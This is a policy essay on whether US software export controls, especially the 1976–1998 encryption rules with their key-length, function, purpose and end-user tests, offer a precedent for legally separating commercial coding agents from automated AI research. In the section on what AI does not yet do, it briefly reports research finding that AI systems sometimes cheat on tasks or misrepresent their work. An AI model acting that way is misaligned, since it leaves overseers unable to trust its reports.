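# Software Export Controls as a Precedent for Separating Coding Agents from Automated AI Research

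## Coding agents, automated AI research and how export law sorts software

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would restrict the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to develop more capable AI, while leaving commercial AI programming tools on sale. The same models are used for both, which raises the practical question of whether a law can separate the two uses. A bank may pay for a model to repair its payment software, while the company that trained the model uses it to repair the software that trains its successor. One proposed rule, the waiting period, would bar a developer for a set time from using a newly trained model in research on more capable ones. Anyone enforcing that rule would have to distinguish repairs to training software from repairs to payment software.

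Governments have tried to divide general-purpose software by purpose before, mostly through export control, the law that governs which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country. The United States applied it to encryption from the 1970s, and in 2013 a group of some forty states extended it to software for breaking into computers. Lawyers call such products dual-use because they have both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. A model that writes code fits this description fairly well.

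A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with little supervision. Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design, code, run and interpret the experiments that make AI more capable. If AI systems did enough of that work, each generation could help build a more capable one, a cycle usually called recursive self-improvement. Most current systems fall well short of this, but the proposals respond to the prospect of it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop of company researchers, academics and officials, describes two dangers. As machines did more of the research, people would understand and control less of it, and they would have less time to react to its results.

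### Where the two activities meet

A coding agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that carries out what the model writes. The user states a goal, such as making a failing test pass. The model outputs a request for the relevant files, and the program supplies them. The model then writes a change to the code and a command to run. The program runs the command and returns the result, which may be an error message, a test score or a timing, and the model writes its next change based on that result. This repeats until the tests pass or the user steps in.

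AI research involves more steps, which Toner and colleagues sort by the two main research jobs at most frontier companies, the firms that build the most capable models. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing time. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs, find efficiency gains, and build datasets and simulated environments. The two jobs overlap in practice.

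In one round of this work, a researcher might suspect that a different mix of training data would make a model better at arithmetic. She picks a small model to test the idea, edits the training code, launches the run on a cluster, checks that it has not crashed, reads the scores, and decides whether the change deserves a trial at full scale. The editing, launching, monitoring and much of the reading are the usual loop of a coding agent, applied to a program that trains a neural network. Forming the hypothesis and deciding whether to scale it up are research proper.

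The middle steps of AI research and ordinary coding can be identical. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of the company's training jobs. An engineer asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to investigate, giving it little more than some text and access to the cluster. Claude went through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while a person would normally have needed two to three days. The work was AI research because the jobs were training AI models, but the method would have been the same if they had been a retailer's nightly stock updates.

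For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path from coding to automated AI research, in which systems first help with programming, then take over parts of research, and finally run whole research cycles. One said that a model really good at coding "is almost already very good at ML R&D" (machine-learning research and development). The interviewers had invited 182 people and found many of the participants through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, so the sample probably leans towards researchers who take the idea seriously.

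Automated AI research is hard to define. Toner and colleagues include any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI, and they deliberately do not separate tools that help a researcher from tools that replace one. That breadth suits a workshop report, but in a statute it would cover every engineer at an AI company who uses a model to complete a line of code. A narrower definition that requires the AI system to do the research itself would have to specify how much of the work is enough.

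### How much of the work AI already does

The most familiar figure is the share of code that AI writes. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. That figure counts production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Its leaders' looser estimate, which includes scripts and experimental code, is 90% or more. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that OpenAI and Google also report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic concedes that lines of code measure quantity over quality. They also don't show who decided what the code should do.

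Anthropic's R&D Automation Index gets closer to that. Its scale, from the research institute Epoch AI, runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4 Claude "leads", which according to Bodkin and colleagues means "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" while a person supervises, corrects and approves. The company put 26% of its AI research and development at that level in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% was at AL3 (collaboration) or above, and none was at AL5.

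The 26% figure is Anthropic's rating of its own product, made with that product. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026. Claude then examined how staff and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to be an artefact of the grading, but the level itself could easily be some way off. For a lawmaker, the definition of AL4 may matter more than the number. A customer who asks a coding agent for a new feature, looks over the result and sends back corrections is using it as the definition describes.

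Anthropic also gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about three times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach four times. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is and should not be read as the speed-up of a real training run. Comparisons between models are sounder because every model starts from the same code. The exercise measures skill at making a program faster, which many customers with no interest in AI research would pay for.

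OpenAI describes its own progress in similar terms. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days' length under human direction. A later update, *Research acceleration* (2026), gives success rates for agents working on their own. Between March and October the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The update is explicitly a study of coding agents and their effect on AI development. OpenAI values its researchers' use of these agents at the list prices of its API, the interface through which outside developers buy access to its models. For the median researcher, this came to $2,400 a day in October. OpenAI therefore measures automated research partly by what its researchers'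 use of a commercial product would cost.

Companies publish all these figures about themselves. The main outside check is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR spent eleven weeks on the company's internal research, and its findings appear in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers remained in control and mostly used the models as assistants. The assessment is seriously limited because, as METR states at the top, Anthropic redacted a majority of the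 evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Outsiders therefore know roughly how large the effect is but very little about which uses of the model produce it, which regulators would need to know to write a rule that singles out those uses.

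### What AI does not yet do

None of this amounts to full automation. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them and 25% in writing code to serve a finished model to users. The company calls the gains jagged and says that humans remain a core part of the research loop. Chan, Winter and colleagues add in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

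The models are weakest at judging what to work on. Anthropic tested this by finding 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and giving its models only the record up to that point. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the AI or the human had suggested the better next step. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the human had done badly. When it ran the same test on 127 moments where the human's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

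In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Anthropic described setting the direction as the only meaningful human role. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This was also a single experiment on a problem with a clear score, which many research questions lack.

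*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the public record, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its successor. It also found that laboratories do not report systematically enough for outsiders to follow the trend. Chan and colleagues draw on the productivity analysis in *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) to conclude that the gains from automation have not reached the threshold at which AI progress would feed on itself, though gains from newer systems are likely approaching it.

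It is hard to draft a law that restricts automated AI research without also restricting coding agents. People still choose the research questions and judge the answers, which are the steps that distinguish research from programming, while most of the steps that AI has taken over are ones it also performs for paying customers. A ban on fully autonomous AI research would currently apply to no system that anyone has disclosed, but a ban on AI doing any substantial part of AI research would cover the ordinary use of a coding agent inside an AI company. This may change soon. METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role", and a law passed only after that happens might come late.

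### How export control works

The cases that follow mainly involve two sets of American regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use goods, software and technology. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover munitions.

Under the EAR, an "export" includes any shipment or transmission out of the United States, even a file sent by email. It also includes releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country, which practitioners call a deemed export. An engineer in Ohio who shows a controlled drawing to a visiting foreign colleague has exported it to the colleague's home country. The deemed export rule covers source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not object code,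 the compiled form that machines run. If a foreign buyer sends an item on to a third country, that is a re-export, and the American rules still apply.

A laboratory that runs its own model on its own machines in California to improve the next model exports nothing, unless it shares controlled technology with foreign staff. Toner and colleagues found that companies often use new models in this way before releasing them.

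The EAR is built around the Commerce Control List, which has ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace, each with five groups, one of them for software. An entry describes an item, often by its measured performance, and gives the reasons for control, such as national security or the spread of nuclear weapons. The exporter finds the entry that fits the product and looks up the destination in a chart of countries. The exporter needs a licence if any of the entry's reasons for control applies to that country. Most ordinary commercial goods match no entry. They are labelled EAR99 and usually ship without a licence, unless the destination, the buyer or the buyer's plans trigger a separate prohibition.

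A licence is official permission for a particular export. BIS decides on applications together with other departments, including Defense, and may refuse them or attach conditions. A licence exception lets a controlled item leave without an individual licence if the export meets stated conditions. One exception, for instance, allows a technician to take controlled tools abroad for a job and bring them back within a year. The exporter judges whether the conditions are met and is liable for mistakes. Wilful violations can bring up to twenty years in prison. A firm that cannot tell which side of a line its product falls on therefore has good reason to hold back sales that the law may well allow, so vague wording is costly even when officials never enforce it.

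The ITAR use a separate list, the US Munitions List, and are much stricter. Items on that list, and technical data about them, need a licence for almost every destination, with few exemptions. The choice of list can therefore determine whether a product succeeds commercially, as makers of encryption software found before 1996, when their products were classed as munitions.

Controls by one country do little if buyers can go elsewhere, so exporting states coordinate. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, replaced the committee through which Western allies had restricted trade with the Soviet bloc. Its 42 members keep common lists of arms and dual-use items, which they change only by consensus. China has never joined. The Arrangement is not a treaty and has no legal force of its own, so a new entry binds an exporter in Germany or the United States only once the European Union or BIS has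 written it into law. Each member then decides its own licence applications. Members can therefore agree to entries that some of them never enact, which is roughly what happened in the United States with the 2013 entries on intrusion software.

### Six tests for sorting an item

Whatever the list or the country, the rules that sort controlled items from free ones rely on a small number of tests.

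| Test | What decides the matter | Example from outside computing |
|---|---|---|
| Technical threshold | Whether a measurable property exceeds a number | A rocket that can carry 500 kg over 300 km falls into the strictest class of missile controls |
| Function | What the item does | US firearms law covers any device that muffles the report of a portable gun |
| Design purpose | What the maker built the item for, often in the words "specially designed" | A bracket made to fit the wing of a fighter aircraft needs a licence; the standard bolt that holds it does not |
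| End use | What the recipient will do with the item | Thiodiglycol goes into ink and also into mustard gas |
| End user | Who the recipient is | A gun dealer may sell a rifle to one customer and must refuse a convicted felon |
| Publication | Whether the item or knowledge is already public | Anyone may take a textbook on rocket engines abroad; a contractor's unpublished engine drawings need a licence |

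The tests call for different evidence. An engineer can usually tell by examining an item whether it meets a technical threshold or performs a given function, and two engineers will mostly agree. The drawback of a threshold is that the number is only a proxy. A missile's range and payload are a fairly good proxy for its ability to deliver a nuclear warhead, but proxies for dangerous AI research may be much worse. A researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed, and whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, complained that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the risk that prompted it.

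Export law can treat two identical parts differently if one firm developed its part for a missile and another developed its part for general sale. The EAR's definition of "specially designed" first covers parts broadly, then exempts some of them. Screws, washers and springs are exempt whatever they fit, and a part can also be exempt if its maker has records from the time of development showing that it was developed for general use. Software is harder to classify by design purpose because a developer can change a program's purpose after release without changing most of its code.

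Sellers depend on buyers for evidence about end use and end users, and buyers may lie. Sellers collect signed statements, and BIS publishes warning signs, such as a customer who declines the usual installation and training, or whose business has no need for the product. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence for items others can buy freely. Checking a buyer's name against the list is easy, but a listed organisation can avoid detection by setting up a new company under another name. Finding out what a legitimate customer does with a product months after delivery is much harder, and for most goods the seller never learns.

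The publication exemption frees items that the other tests would control. American rules mostly exempt information and software that is already public, partly to protect free speech and partly because a licence cannot make public information secret again. Several tests can apply to one item in turn. For example, a drawing may need a licence because its author made it for a rocket above the 300 km range threshold, but it no longer needs one once someone with the authority to release it has published it.

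## Encryption controls by key length and purpose, 1976–1996

Between the 1970s and 1996, American officials applied most of these tests to encryption, often several to the same product. Encryption software scrambles a message using a secret number, the key, and only someone with the right key can unscramble it. The same program can protect a bank transfer or a military order, so officials had to separate the uses of a single technology.

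### Why encryption was a munition

For some thirty years after the Second World War, hardly anyone except governments bought encryption equipment. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, compare it to nuclear energy, an almost entirely military technology at the time, and say it is unsurprising that the government put all of it on the Munitions List, whatever its function. They are critics of the later controls. Both worked for the computer maker Sun Microsystems, and Whitfield Diffie had helped invent the techniques that made the policy hard to sustain.

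In 1976 Diffie and Martin Hellman, of Stanford University, published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. A year later the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) for its own sensitive but unclassified data and recommended it to business. The standard's key was 56 binary digits, or bits, long, down from 128 in IBM's original design, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had advised on the changes. Banks in particular adopted DES, and a civilian market for encryption began to develop.

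The NSA, which protects the government's communications and intercepts other people's (signals intelligence), first tried to restrain cryptography research. One of its employees unofficially warned a professional society that a Stanford talk on public-key cryptography might break export law, but the talk went ahead. The agency also put a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's patent application and later lifted it. A study group formed at its request recommended only that researchers voluntarily submit papers for review, and the NSA has seldom asked for changes. Encryption products were easier to control than ideas, and no law restricted the use of encryption inside the United States, so the government turned to controlling their export.

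According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study Congress requested, the controls served two purposes. They delayed the spread of strong encryption abroad, and they let the government monitor and influence commercial products, since a company that wanted to export had to show officials how its product worked. Senior intelligence officials accepted that encryption would eventually reduce what they could collect, but they wanted to delay that loss.

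The delay mattered because of how agencies intercept messages. Diffie and Landau explain that an interception device must select messages to record within a fraction of a second. If few messages are encrypted, encryption marks a message as interesting. If many are, even weakly, they fill the agency's disks and make selection harder. The NSA therefore had more to fear from modest encryption built into every office program than from an excellent product with a few hundred users. The National Research Council made the same point about Pretty Good Privacy, a free email encryption program whose author, Philip Zimmermann, was under criminal investigation until January 1996. It said that two copies abroad would pose no plausible threat to national security but 20 million might. The regulations had no test for the number of users, so officials had to rely on other properties of a product.

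### How officials judged a product

Category XIII of the Munitions List covered software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". To sell such software abroad, a company could apply to the State Department for a munitions licence, which normally specified the product, the customer and the permitted use. The seller had to write those limits into its contract and take reasonable steps to enforce them. Some licences covered a distributor with many customers, but most sales needed a separate licence.

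The alternative was a commodity jurisdiction request, which asked the State Department to rule that a product belonged on the Commerce Control List. If the request succeeded, the government reviewed the product once, and the company could then sell it in most countries without asking again. The Commerce Department also had to decide licence applications within 120 days and, by law, to consider foreign availability, meaning whether buyers could get an equivalent product elsewhere. The State Department had no deadline and could ignore foreign availability, and applicants could not challenge its licensing decisions in court. Even a successful request usually moved only the object code to the Commerce Control List. The source code stayed on the Munitions List because a buyer could modify it. By 1996, two programmers had challenged this rule in court.

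Altman and McGlone's *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls* reports that the State Department relied almost entirely on the NSA to decide what needed a licence and who should get one. The department could also refuse or delay a sale that the NSA was willing to allow. When an American bank wanted encryption for its branch in China, the department held up the export because of China's human rights record, and the contract went to a Swiss firm. Encryption was on the same list as weapons, so sanctions aimed at weapons also applied to it.

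Officials and companies gave the National Research Council conflicting accounts of how export licensing worked. Officials reported that they approved nearly all applications, within days or a few weeks. Companies replied that they did not file applications that officials had already told them would fail, and that the reported times left out much longer negotiations over changes to the product. Both accounts could be accurate, in which case the approval rate is a poor measure of how many exports the controls prevented.

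The reasons for a refusal were sometimes classified, so a company might not learn what to change. Many firms avoided any product that might cause trouble. Large firms had lawyers to guide them, and small firms were the most likely to leave out encryption. One technology company wanted only to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices. Officials called the case a rubber stamp, but the company was still waiting for approval after more than a year.

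### Sorting by function

The first large relaxation distinguished products by what they used encryption techniques for. Some products kept messages secret, which the regulations called confidentiality. Others confirmed who sent a message or that nobody had altered it (authentication), or checked a password before letting someone into a system (access control). In 1987 the government began moving products without confidentiality functions to the Commerce list case by case, and in 1990 it moved them all. This did little to reduce the NSA's ability to read messages, because an authenticated message can still be sent in readable form.

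Controlling encryption by purpose was difficult because the same algorithm can both authenticate and encrypt messages. DES works on blocks of 64 bits. To authenticate a message, a program encrypts the first block, mixes the result into the second block before encrypting that, and continues to the end. It sends only the final result, along with the readable message. The recipient, who has the same key, repeats the calculation and compares the answers. If the program instead sends the result for every block and leaves out the readable text, it has encrypted the message. A programmer with the source code could turn an authentication program into an encryption program by changing a few lines.

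Officials responded by looking beyond a product's stated function. The exceptions for authentication and access control did not mention key length, but Altman and McGlone report that the NSA and the Commerce Department typically asked about it anyway. Unusually strong encryption in a simple product suggested that the maker had another use in mind.

Companies and universities responded by removing more than the law required. Kerberos, a program that checks the identity of network users, had a small amount of code that could also encrypt a connection. American sites distributed its source code over the internet. To stay clear of the export rules, most of them removed all the cryptographic code, including the DES module and every call to it, which left foreign users with a version that could not authenticate anyone. The National Research Council knew of nobody who had asked for a ruling on an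 authentication-only version, and it considered the question open. One company told the council's committee that it had removed every cryptographic feature from a product, including authentication features that it could have exported. It may not have known about the exemption. The committee found that many vendors either did not know about the exemptions or did not trust them.

### Sorting by purpose and customer

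Banks received the most generous treatment. The State Department gave up control of products "specifically designed, developed or modified for use in machines for banking or money transactions", whatever the strength of their encryption, if they could be used only for such transactions. National security officials accepted that the world's financial system was worth protecting, and banks were the main commercial buyers of encryption when the officials wrote the exemption. It combined a design-purpose test with an end-use test and worked fairly well for cash machines and interbank networks, where specialised equipment handles a narrow kind of message.

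The rule for "money transactions" became harder to apply once shops and their customers began to send payments over the internet. By 1995 at least one vendor had permission to export strong encryption for electronic commerce, but only for a small portion of each transaction message. Ordinary business letters also contain prices and account numbers, and it is hard to tell from the rule which parts of them deserve protection.

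Officials also applied an end-user test that was not written into the regulations. They generally licensed encryption stronger than the ordinary export limit to American-controlled companies and to banks of any nationality, for internal use. They never specified how much stronger it could be, but they often approved 56-bit DES and sometimes longer keys. After a case-by-case review, an American company with a subsidiary in Frankfurt could therefore usually protect its own traffic with stronger encryption.

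Vendors often could not find out in advance whether a foreign customer counted as American-controlled. Ownership was only part of the test, since a minority shareholding or a contractual right might also amount to control. Joint ventures and outside suppliers did not fit the test well. A multinational company with customer support offices in China suffered a break-in in which Chinese nationals apparently copied documents and computer files. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the site did not easily qualify because a Chinese company owned it, even though officials had meant the practice to protect American businesses like this one.

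A representative of a major American bank told the committee that a single US citizen working on the bank's software in England could "taint" it, bringing it under American export rules.

### Programs with room for encryption

The State Department and the NSA treated software as a munition if it had a socket, a ready-made connection for an encryption module, even when the software itself contained no encryption. The text of the ITAR never mentioned such software, but the agencies reasoned that it already had a latent ability to encrypt. If only finished encryption products had been controlled, a company could have exported a word processor with a socket, and the customer could have inserted a module bought elsewhere to create the product that the company was not allowed to export.

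This extended the controls to a common way of building software, in which programmers divide large programs into modules with defined connections between them so that the parts are easier to replace and repair. One vendor told the National Research Council that it hesitated to use modules at all. It feared that even a connection hidden inside the object code would fail an export review, because a skilled person could find it and swap in different encryption. Another vendor, whose customers assembled its main product from parts, found no sensible way to export it with encryption and gave its American customers much weaker protection than it could have offered.

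General-purpose interfaces were even harder to classify, because the same interface might accept a module for compressing files, making backups or encrypting text. The committee thought it very difficult to justify refusing a licence for a program merely because somebody could use its interface for encryption.

Microsoft eventually got approval for a version of its Windows NT operating system with a cryptographic socket. Windows would load only modules that Microsoft had digitally signed, so a foreign customer could not simply insert a stronger one. This depended on a single company controlling what went into the socket, and it would not have worked for software distributed as source code that people could edit. The committee's list of apparently legal ways around the rules also included a US company selling a program's source code without encryption to a foreign firm, which could add its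 own and sell the result.

### The 40-bit limit

In 1992 the NSA and the software industry agreed on a simpler test for mass-market software. A product would move automatically to the Commerce list if it encrypted with RSA Data Security's RC2 or RC4 algorithm and its key was no longer than 40 bits. Several conditions stopped companies from building something stronger out of permitted parts. A program that contained both algorithms could not run the same data through both, and neither the user nor another program could alter the encryption or key handling. Public-key systems used to exchange keys were also limited to 512 bits.

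Officials could check a product's encryption without reading the program. The State Department sent the vendor test data and a random key. The vendor encrypted the data and returned the result, and the product qualified if the result was correct. This was the most predictable rule in the system, but its conditions appeared in a State Department newsletter, and the department could change them without public comment.

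The number 40 had no analytical basis that the National Research Council could discover. The committee thought it was most likely a political compromise.

A key of 40 bits is a string of 40 ones and zeros, so there are 2<sup>40</sup> possible keys, about 1.1 trillion. Someone without the key can try each one until the message makes sense, which on average means trying half of them. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key takes 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, times as long to find this way. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer in 1992 could have found a 40-bit key in about a month.

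Three public demonstrations tested these numbers.

| Demonstration | Target | Equipment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, summer 1995 | 40-bit RC4 | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days, after trying a little over half the keys |
| A student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, January 1996 | 40-bit RC4 | One graphics computer costing $83,000 | 8 days; 15 days would cover every key |
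| Electronic Frontier Foundation, July 1998 | 56-bit DES | One purpose-built machine with about 1,800 custom chips, costing under $250,000 | 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the keys |

Doligez decrypted a message to the online order form of Netscape, which made the leading web browser, and recovered the invented name and address it contained. He pointed out that many people had access to as much computing power as he had used, so the exportable version of Netscape's security could not withstand amateurs.

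The student's computer tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed it would have needed some 2,750 years to try every 56-bit key, which made DES look very safe in January 1996. The 1998 machine, built by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that opposed the controls, tested about 90 billion keys a second. It could have tried every 56-bit key in about nine days and every 40-bit key in 12 seconds. The comparison is loose because the two machines attacked different algorithms. Still, the 1998 machine cost roughly three times as much as the student's computer and was 100,000 times as fast, mostly because its chips did nothing except test DES keys.

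A fixed key length therefore made clear which products a company could export, but the security it provided kept changing. In January 1996 a panel of cryptographers judged 56 bits increasingly inadequate and recommended at least 90. The NSA must also have been unhappy with 40 bits. A thief who wants a particular file can spend eight days of computing on it, but an agency sorting through millions of messages as they pass cannot spend that long on each. Diffie and Landau believe that even 40-bit encryption would have been a formidable barrier to signals intelligence if a few per cent of the world's communications had used it.

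### Whether the controls worked

The government's best argument for export controls was that they kept encryption from becoming standard, even if determined adversaries could still get it. William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, admitted to a House committee in July 1997 that anyone could get encryption from foreign firms or the internet. *The Encryption Debate* (Best, 1998) reports his argument that legitimate customers would want the support that American companies could best provide, and that few businesses would trust a program downloaded from the internet. NSA officials expected American encryption to become the standard for international business once companies could sell it with full support, so immediate decontrol would cause a loss of intelligence, including on military targets. People often choose convenience even for sensitive matters, as they did when they discussed secrets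 on ordinary telephones, and the NSA benefited as long as the convenient option was unencrypted.

The National Research Council largely accepted this reasoning. Its committee had 16 members, 13 of them with security clearances, and its chairman had been a senior State Department official under President Reagan. The committee concluded that the controls had significantly slowed the spread of encryption. American firms made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and very few foreign firms offered general-purpose software with encryption built in, so foreign products had not yet replaced the American ones that the controls blocked.

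Critics pointed to a survey by the security company Trusted Information Systems, which had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. The committee was less impressed by this count. The surveyors had brochures for the products but physical copies of fewer than 10% of them. Most of the products were separate security programs, which people use less than encryption built into software they already have. The brochures and manuals also revealed serious defects. One British product accepted a single-character key, and a Danish one restricted keys to typeable characters, which could reduce a 56-bit key to less than 40 bits in practice. The committee had no reason to think that comparable American products were better on average. An amateur reviewer had opened the "protected" files of four out of eight popular American programs in under two hours.

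The government's evidence was also limited. Major powers made their own encryption, which American export law could not restrict. Low use of encryption abroad was weak evidence that the controls worked, because few people used it in the United States either, where the law allowed any strength. The committee supposed that the controls and lack of interest both played a part. Low use in the United States cannot show how much each mattered, because the export rules had also weakened the products sold there.

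### What they cost

The most clearly documented harm from the export controls was weaker encryption for American users. American software companies made about half their sales abroad, and marketing and maintaining two versions of each program was expensive, so many sold the weaker version to everyone. Netscape sold a 128-bit browser in shops, but the downloadable version had to meet the export limit, and far more Americans used it because it was more convenient. Microsoft shipped Windows NT with 40-bit encryption to all customers. American users could install something stronger, but many would not bother. The FBI, which worried about criminals using encryption, told the committee that export controls may well have slowed sales inside the United States.

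The cost in lost exports was much less certain. The committee could not establish the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. A low estimate counted only specialised security products, worth several hundred million dollars a year, while a high estimate counted all the hardware and software that might include encryption, worth many tens of billions. A lost sale is also hard to define, because a foreign customer might avoid American suppliers over the licensing rules, the price or both. The suppliers might never know that the customer existed. The Software Publishers Association cited $160 million in known losses for 1993, while another trade group estimated that $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue was at risk. The committee thought the low estimate was already significant and likely to grow.

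It was more concerned with foreign competitors. Companies rarely switch once they have built their operations around one vendor's software, so customers lost during a few years of controls might be lost for good. If foreign firms took over the market, the US government would also know less about the encryption used worldwide and have less influence over it. The controls could eventually destroy the advantages that made them effective. RSA Data Security had already agreed with the Chinese government to fund the development of new encryption software by Chinese scientists, and a British supplier of internet software was advertising 128-bit encryption that American firms could not match abroad.

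### What the committee recommended

The National Research Council concluded that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and that the government should gradually relax the controls but not abolish them. It recommended that products with 56-bit DES qualify automatically for the Commerce list, as 40-bit products already did, if vendors gave the government full technical specifications in confidence and designed the products so that customers could not apply DES repeatedly for stronger protection. It also wanted to keep the exemptions for banking and authentication, and the embargoes on hostile states.

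The main argument for keeping some controls was that they gave the intelligence agencies time to adjust to wider use of encryption and let the government see the effects of each relaxation before making another. Officials had made a similar argument, but the committee gave more weight to the damage that the existing limits were doing to American security. Its members with security clearances had seen the classified evidence and concluded that the broad policy argument did not depend on it. That is some reason to doubt that classified facts would have justified the 40-bit limit, although outsiders cannot check.

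The committee also recommended raising the permitted strength periodically as technology improved. In 1996, it considered 56-bit DES adequate for most commercial purposes. The government allowed much freer export of 56-bit products in September 1998, two months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation broke a 56-bit key in less than three days.

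## How the encryption controls were loosened, 1996–2010

The Clinton administration adopted part of the committee's advice within months. From the end of 1996, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop products whose messages the authorities could read, a condition the committee had not recommended.

### Key recovery as the price of 56 bits

In November 1996 President Clinton ordered encryption products removed from the Munitions List, except those designed or adapted for military use. The rule that carried out the order, published in the Federal Register (1996) on 30 December, divided products by the purpose they were designed for. A cipher unit built for an army radio stayed with the State Department, while a word processor that could encrypt files moved to the Commerce Department.

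The move gave exporters limited relief. They still needed a licence for every country except Canada unless an exception applied, and the Justice Department gained a vote on encryption exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The president also suspended one of the main advantages of the Commerce list for exporters, the duty to consider whether comparable products were available abroad. He said officials could not discuss foreign products in public or in court without revealing classified information.

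The administration's larger aim was key recovery, a system in which a third party keeps a spare key or the means to rebuild one. This helps a company whose employee has lost a key, and it lets police with legal authority read messages without the user's knowledge. Under the new rule, a product with key recovery could use a key of any length. An exporter could ship it to all but seven countries after a single review, provided the exporter named a key holder that the Commerce Department accepted.

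For two years from January 1997, companies could also export 56-bit products without key recovery if they filed a satisfactory business and marketing plan for products with key recovery. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, renamed BIS in 2002, checked their progress against agreed milestones every six months before renewing the permission.

None of the six tests describes this condition. If two companies offered the same customer identical 56-bit programs, only the one with an approved plan could lawfully sell, so an inspector could not have determined which sale was lawful by examining the programs. The government was using its power over one product to influence what a company built next.

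Business, consumer and privacy groups objected to the government's role in deciding who would hold the spare keys and who could obtain them. The administration soon began to make exceptions. In May 1997 it agreed to approve products of any key length, without key recovery, if their makers designed them specifically for financial transactions. By the end of 1998 it had abolished the plans and the six-monthly reviews. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption*, a 1999 defence of the controls, still called the government's talks with industry a success because companies were promoting "recoverable" products. These let someone other than the user, such as a server operator, access the readable text, but they didn't require the worldwide network of key holders that the administration had planned.

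### Relief by sector

The rule that replaced the plans, published in the Federal Register (1998) on 31 December, based its limits on key length, the customer and the intended use. Products of up to 56 bits could go to almost any customer outside the seven embargoed countries after a technical review. For stronger products, the rules depended on the customer. American companies could send encryption of any strength to their foreign subsidiaries for internal use. Insurers, hospitals and online shops in approved countries could also receive strong encryption, as banks already could.

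Each category needed its own limits. The health category excluded foreign drug makers and foreign military hospitals. An online shop could encrypt orders, payments and delivery notices, but could not use the product for general messaging, joint engineering projects or messages between its customers. The seller had to report the names and addresses of its health and retail customers, although these reveal little about what a customer encrypts.

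*Easy Guide to Encryption Export Controls* (Denning and Baugh, 1999) uses a table of ten kinds of user and about twenty kinds of product to set out that year's rules. A 128-bit program could go to a bank in an approved country under a licence exception, but sending it to a law firm in the same building would have required an individual licence, even if both used it to protect the same contract.

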